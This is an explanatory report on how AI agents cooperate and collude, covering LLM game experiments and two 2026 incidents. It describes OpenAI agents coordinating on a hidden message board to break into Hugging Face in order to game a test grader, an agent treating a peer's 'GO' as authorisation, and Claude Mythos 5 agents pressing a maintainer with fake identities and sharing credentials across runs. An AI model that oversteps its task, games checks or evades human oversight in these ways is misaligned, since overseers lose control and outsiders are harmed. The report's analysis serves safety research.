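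This is the clearest sign that Q-learning's trouble with new partners may not extend to language models. But it comes from one small model choosing from a short list of prices, and the cheaper GPT-5-nano set the competitive price from the start with nearly every partner. The new partner also stayed for all 50 rounds, so the experiment still tested a long relationship, only with a different rival.

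### Language models with changing partners

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the partner in every round. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which each player gains by not cooperating: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name prices and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

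In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. A score of 0 means everyone cheats, and 1 means everyone cooperates fully.

| How the agents met | Average score |
|---|---|
| Once, with no other help | 0.07 |
| Repeatedly, with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, with that partner's recent history | 0.32 |
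| The same, plus the history of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Once, with a mediator that could act for them | 0.70 |
| Once, with binding contracts for payments | 0.80 |

Lasting partners helped much more than ratings did. Scores vary across games by about 0.14 around the averages for the two kinds of repeated play, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference between the two versions with changing partners is too small to interpret with confidence. Still, knowing the context of a partner's past moves should help in theory, and it clearly did not help these models much.

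Patience did not have the predicted effect either. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. This made no difference to cooperation with a fixed partner. With changing partners, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the discount-factor threshold implies. The models apparently did not calculate whether future punishment outweighed an immediate gain, although they often justified their choices as maximising their own points.

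The models also handled reputations oddly. When a partner had cheated in the previous round, they cheated that partner 80 to 100% of the time, which is at least a form of community enforcement. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except Gemini failed to cooperate in 50 to 100% of their opening moves. An agent that starts this way gives its next partner a reason to cheat it, whoever that partner is.

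Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, removed the reputations as well. In each episode, every pair among five copies of a small openly available model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents remembered a partner's moves within the ten rounds, but between episodes they kept only a history without names, so they could not tell whether they had met a partner before. Their prompts stated that the game would last exactly ten rounds. In theory, a known last round should make cooperation fail completely, as it should have among the airlines with a fixed departure date.

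The researchers then told two of the five agents to be "resilient cooperators", who forgive occasional cheating and don't exploit the final rounds. This raised cooperation by the other agents by about 9 percentage points among the three models that reason before answering. Among the two that answer directly, it lowered cooperation by about 10 points, as if the others were taking advantage. These changes are modest, and the five models have at most 12 billion parameters, but the results show that a few agents with fixed habits can raise or lower cooperation in an anonymous population.

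In a separate test, Jung and colleagues had the models play a single round against a stranger whose public score, from −5 to +5, was based on its recent moves. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. Telling a model that its own move would go on its public record raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the others.

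In theory, the score in this test can't support cooperation with the payoffs used above (3, 5, 1 and 0), because it counts only an agent's own moves. An agent loses a point for cheating a known cheat, just as it would for cheating an honest stranger. The models responded to the score anyway, even when they were told that their own move was anonymous, so no later partner could reward them for it. They probably learned from human text to treat people with good reputations well. This habit can support cooperation where incentives don't, but a better-informed or differently trained agent could exploit it. The reasoning models showed a hint of such exploitation in the anonymous version, where they sometimes cheated strangers with the highest score more often than those with the next highest.

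### Agents that meet once

Retaliation can't sustain collusion between two agents that meet once and keep no names or records. Neither gives any weight to a next meeting, so any gain from cheating is enough to make them cheat. But shorter relationships would do little to stop agents that reach the same high price through shared habits, as Lee's Gemini sellers did, or that already want the same thing.

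The agents' principals may deal with each other far more often than the agents do. A company that books one conference a year, through a new agent each time, may use the same hotel chain for a decade. If each side's agents keep notes in a customer file that later agents can read, the hotel's agent can retaliate for what happened the year before, even if it is a different program.

On eBay, a buyer and seller often deal with each other only once, so a dissatisfied buyer can't retaliate by taking its next order elsewhere. It can, however, leave a bad rating that other buyers read. An operator of a marketplace for AI agents could set up a similar system by giving each agent a lasting identity and publishing its ratings. This would make honest delivery worthwhile for agents that expect to meet each customer once. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can also be collusion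 at other people's expense. Lasting identities also make such collusion easier, because members of a price ring could refuse to deal with any seller that had undercut any of them.

A cheat can come back under a new name unless replacing an identity entails a loss. Wolitzky describes a remedy that Friedman and Resnick analysed in 2001, in which newcomers accept worse terms until they have proved themselves. With the earlier payoffs, cheating gains 4. If newcomers earn the competitive 6 instead of 10 for one period, a cheat who returns under a new name loses 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, so cheating is still profitable. Two such periods raise the loss to about 7.4, which deters cheating. Honest newcomers bear the same loss, and this is a heavier burden for agents than for people because operators may start new agents every day.

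Ratings support different kinds of cooperation depending on who writes them. Customers have no reason to mark a seller down for low prices, so their ratings reward good service and don't help a cartel. A cartel needs a record of price cuts, either from other sellers or from a public price history that names them. A marketplace could therefore publish customers' ratings under lasting seller names and keep past prices private, although sellers could still build their own history by looking up each other's current prices.

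Letting both sides rate each other can also discourage criticism. In eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. Buyers who expected this had reason to keep quiet about a bad purchase. In 2008, eBay switched to rating only sellers. AI agents that check each other's work would be similarly tempted to withhold criticism if each could rate the other, so the agent under review should not be able to rate its reviewer.

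The same reasoning applies to the two coding agents that approve each other's changes. If their payoffs resembled those of the pricing game, a company could break a tacit exchange of approvals by drawing each reviewer at random from 50 others, which lowers the weight on the next meeting with the same partner from 0.95 to about 0.28. But if the agents share a file recording who rejected whose work, any of them can punish a strict reviewer on another's behalf, and a large pool no longer prevents the exchange.

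## Communication and shared aims

A shared file is useful even to agents that have nobody to punish for cheating. Two agents stuck on the same problem can use it to record what each has tried, and neither gains by misleading the other. The pricing experiments don't cover this case, because their sellers can't communicate and each has a reason to cheat.

A pricing cartel is a mixed-motive situation, because each member could gain by cheating the others. In a common-interest situation, no agent could.

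Suppose two agents need the same document, which is in one of two archives, and each agent has time to search only one. An agent that finds it can send the other a copy at no cost. The document is worth 10 to each agent, and the table shows what each earns on average.

| | Second agent searches archive A | Second agent searches archive B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent searches archive A | 5 each | 10 each |
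| First agent searches archive B | 10 each | 5 each |

If the two agents have agreed to search different archives, one that breaks the agreement cuts its own average earnings from 10 to 5. It would therefore keep to the plan even with a stranger it will never meet again and with nobody watching. The plan needs no enforcement, but the agents still have to find each other and divide the work. Agents that don't know about each other each find the document half the time and earn 5 on average. Agents that share what they find but can't plan ahead pick different archives half the time and earn 7.5 on average. If they can use one message before the search to divide the archives, each earns 10.

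Adding members weakens a cartel because each extra seller takes customers from the others, but adding agents helps a search because sharing a copy of a document doesn't reduce its value to the agent that found it. If a document is in one of 20 archives and each agent can check only one, a lone agent finds it 5% of the time. Twenty agents that pick archives at random and share the result succeed 64% of the time, and twenty that divide up the list always succeed.

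Changing the scoring can turn one situation into the other. If only the first agent to hand in the document were paid, the finder would keep it to itself. If sending copies took time the sender needed for its own work, each agent would rather leave the sending to another.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone.

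*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board where the agents had met.

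OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that week. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the specified way, which they had not intended. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

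These agents had many different tasks, so a solution to one would have helped only the few agents that shared it. Nearly all of them, however, had the same grader. Many already had the right flag, obtained improperly, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. A general way past that check would have helped every stuck agent, and one agent's use of it would have taken nothing from another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

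The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Agents can evidently organise around a shared mistake as easily as around a shared interest.

The attack began as a search for information about the grader, which the agents hoped to find in data stored on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the model's classifications, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the differences are large. Most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something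 useful rather than because another agent told them to.

### One coordinator and many rules

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. The second agent decided it should delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, nine had worked on something that traced back to the second agent.

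The first coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents did, including the one that had made the decisive technical advance, and the first coordinator lost interest when its own enquiries there produced nothing. No agent could appoint a leader or make others obey one. Agents followed whoever had a useful plan, as we would expect from the archive example, where a searcher loses nothing by accepting a sensible division of the list.

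The agents also invented rules as they needed them. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, or claim to be the owner of a job. Some set up personal mailboxes. The first, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, a few others copied it, and the practice spread. A convention like this needs no penalty, because an agent that ignores it mainly makes its own messages harder to find.

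One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared while the owner was not responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to restore it, and looked for a precedent. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner thanked it on returning.

The rules worked less well when agents were in a hurry or wanted to use the same resource at once. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and decided to restore it and post a veto. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one group's constant updates were blocking another group's queue and that the first group had ignored requests to pause. Unlike information, queue capacity is limited, so here the agents' interests did conflict. The investigators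 describe agents responding with complaints and counter-orders. An agent that broke a HOLD does not seem to have lost access to what the others knew, which is the penalty a cartel would have needed.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A reputation system also needs lasting identities, but the agents used theirs to prevent mix-ups.

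### Volunteers

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. That agent would then almost certainly fail its own task, while the others learned something. The agents' interests diverged in this part of the incident, because each would have preferred that another take the risk.

Agents volunteered anyway. One agreed to try something that might crash its run and promised to report back, but sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the test. The coordinator later appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer. One recruit promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had already ruined its own chances and had nothing to lose, while the result would help hundreds. The message ended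 "please honor commit", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead.

In a large group, even a small concern for others can be enough for an agent to volunteer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise each of 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point. An agent that valued only its own score would refuse, but one that valued each other agent's pass at 2% of its own would accept, because it would value the others' gains at 300 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.06, more than the 0.05 it gives up.

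Many volunteers gave up less than that, because they believed they were already disqualified or had almost run out of budget. Agents were less generous when they had more to lose. For example, the agent that first suggested one kind of experiment prepared a more ambitious version to run at the end of its task, then deleted it minutes before finishing because the risk to its score outweighed the small benefit. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found little sign of free-riding. Agents usually posted their discoveries at once, often noting in their reasoning that this would help their peers and not themselves.

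### The agents that refused

Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to stay out because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes others that walked away, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

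Agents could also refuse plans proposed within the group. One agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and considered asking politely for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto, under the same rule that had helped organise the intrusion. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person, and the first agent dropped it.

No agent told a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

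One agent's refusal to join a group search matters much less than one seller's refusal to join a cartel. The seller can undercut the cartel's price, and each customer who switches gives the members less reason to keep that price high. The agent's refusal only leaves the group with one fewer searcher. To stop the others, it would have to warn someone with the power to intervene.

### How the swarm differed from a cartel

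Some of the Hugging Face agents called themselves a swarm, and the word suits them better than "cartel". A pricing program can signal only through its price, and its rival has to infer what a rise means. The Hugging Face agents could tell each other what they had found, what they wanted and who should do what. But communication alone does not explain how well they cooperated. The vending-machine agents could also write to each other, and they broke their price agreements within days. Anthropic's copies of Claude could leave each other notes, but they sabotaged one another's work when their instructions clashed. The Hugging Face agents also shared a goal, and all of them could achieve it.

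The swarm formed much faster than collusion between Q-learning programs, which took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. Dozens of agents were working together within hours of the first message. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' speed, because it leaves out what they had learned in training. The Q-learning programs started with no knowledge of their market, whereas these agents began with a language, a habit of cooperation and, for the internal model, some practice with message boards.

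The greatest difference is what held the group together. The Q-learning programs answered a price cut with a price war. In the exchanges that Wijk and colleagues quote, agents pressed reluctant volunteers with arguments about the good of the group, appeals to promises and urgent deadlines, but did not threaten to retaliate. Most contributions needed no pressure.

Nobody has run the equivalent of a forced-deviation test on the swarm, for instance by copying the board, making one agent withhold what it knows, and seeing whether the others stop helping it. The investigators also could not query the internal model. The claim that the agents did not punish each other is therefore an inference from what they wrote and did, and it might not hold for a longer-lived group in which some members began to free-ride on the others' work.

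Several defences against cartels would have done little to hinder this group. Hiding who had posted which message would have made retaliation harder, but the agents did not depend on retaliation. Giving each agent new partners every day would have spread the discoveries further.

### Claude Mythos 5 across separate runs

A second incident, later the same month, shows that this kind of cooperation is not confined to OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious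 code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing platform GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use it.

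An agent cannot be repaid or punished after its run has finished, so a repeated game between the helper and its successors cannot explain this help. The agents were copies of one model with the same task, and each seems to have valued the others' success.

The evidence is thinner than in the OpenAI case. The actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, with a few related ones elsewhere. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompt is not a full explanation, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI could not establish to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

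### What training as subagents contributed

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the models' habit of cooperating to training. The company trains its models to launch a small number of subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information through an official tool. Cooperating with other agents is rewarded in these exercises because it gets the work done. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this to cooperating with agents they were not supposed to know about, through whatever channel they could find.

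OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases of such improvised contact. Typically, one agent had left a note for its own later use, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. In May 2026, an agent that was missing a file left a message asking whoever had it to upload it. During one training run of the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level, but more serious contact, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

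This explanation is plausible, and it comes from the only organisation that could examine the training. But OpenAI inferred it from the incident, and does not report training a comparison model without subagent exercises to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The same records also fit a simpler account, in which agents that happened on a message board scored better and training reinforced that specific behaviour. If subagent training taught a general readiness to work with other agents, other companies' models with similar training should show it too, even if they never had access to a hidden board. The simpler account gives no reason to expect this.

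OpenAI also found that its agents did not reliably distrust instructions from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although the other had no more authority than it did. Perhaps it had been trained as a subagent and had learned to treat confident instructions as orders.

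In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models in a similar way and argues that confirming this would help. Anderson would worry less if subagent training explained most of the coordination than if agents had learned, from training on hard tasks in general, that recruiting others is a good strategy. A developer can change the subagent exercises, but a strategy that helps with most hard tasks would be much harder to train away.

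### How behaviour spread

Before the technical advance of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent confirmed that the method worked, the share rose to more than 90% within the day. One agent wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Anderson takes such reasoning as a sign that bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, and that a group can be less safe than its members would be alone. But Anderson also cautions that agents mostly discovered the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the ones that joined were already misbehaving to some degree. The example of others may have given them an excuse more than a motive. They also learned that others were attacking Hugging Face at the same time as they learned that the attack now worked, and knowing that it worked could have drawn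 them in even if the others' example had no influence.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a replay. They could show agents the same technical news with and without the messages revealing that hundreds of others had joined, then compare how many took part. If the numbers barely differed, useful information would account for most of the spread. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found misaligned behaviour passing between agents fairly easy to contain for now. Anderson also notes that a simulation may miss the ideas that would catch on in practice.

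Agents can also fail together without communicating. If thousands of copies of one model work in the same code repository, a single misleading document in it could affect them all in the same way. Anderson therefore recommends that the system monitoring a group of agents run on a different model, ideally one from another family. The same reasoning applies to Drexler's critic models, since copies of one model add no protection if they fail together.

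Anderson goes further and argues that groups formed in this way will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members. An agent with a modest goal can often reach it alone, so the agents that look for help will be those that want more. The Hugging Face incident supports this only in part, because the agents sought each other out when they were stuck, but over several days their aim remained to pass a test. Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

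### What the incident can't settle

The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. They joined largely because their tasks could not be solved. OpenAI had also given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and the chance that an agent joined the board rose with its budget. Agents with solvable tasks and ordinary budgets had less reason to look for other agents, and most didn't.

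The safeguards were also weaker than in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that, in the same test, its models could attack systems outside their task over a hundred times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. This is an encouraging result for break-ins, but it does not show that agents under those conditions would stop cooperating, because OpenAI measured attacks, not messages.

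Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI, over three visits, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. There was so much text that they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. These problems should affect the counts of agents and messages less than the accounts of what the agents wanted.

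All the agents belonged to one developer, and nearly all ran on one model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish agents that one organisation governs from agents that several organisations send into a shared environment. No organisation can control the whole system in the second setting, and the researchers expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures there. Two airlines' agents, for example, compete for the same passengers, so each gains if the other's information is wrong. They would then have reason to bluff on a shared message board, and any agreement between them would need some way to punish cheats, as in the pricing game.

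Whether one agent's success reduces another's is a better guide to which kind of situation they are in than whether they work for the same company. Agents that work for one company can compete, as the researchers' agents did over the overnight computing budget, and agents of rival companies can share an aim. Suppose a government office requires a slow manual check before it accepts any company's form, and several firms' agents are waiting for it. A trick that skips the check would help all the firms without losing any of them customers, so their agents could share it as freely as the Hugging Face agents shared their discoveries.

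### Collusion is not the only failure

Developers could respond to the July incidents by training agents to distrust each other. OpenAI is building exercises that teach its models to reject unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anderson warns developers not to "over-anchor on collusion", because each way of training groups of agents has its own hazards.

Training that always rewards cooperation may produce agents that drop their own task for whatever the group wants. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a shared task gives it a reason to exaggerate that contribution and to hide work from colleagues who might claim the credit. As in the archive example, this scoring would turn a common-interest situation into a mixed-motive one. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit each other. Anderson writes that Anthropic traced the lying and price-fixing of its vending-machine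 agents partly to training exercises meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anderson also writes that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still found that this model joined some cartels.

Distrust also has drawbacks. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments already failed to pass on requests and to settle whose work mattered most, and an agent that treated every message from another agent as suspect would probably do worse. An agent very strongly committed to its own task could also be harder for people to correct and more likely to fight others whose instructions conflict with its own.

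Agents can cause harm together without sharing an aim. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude divide a spying campaign into small jobs, which other Claude agents carried out. Those agents did not need to know the campaign's purpose. The group exploited the fact that each job looked harmless by itself, and training agents to avoid collusion would not have addressed that weakness.
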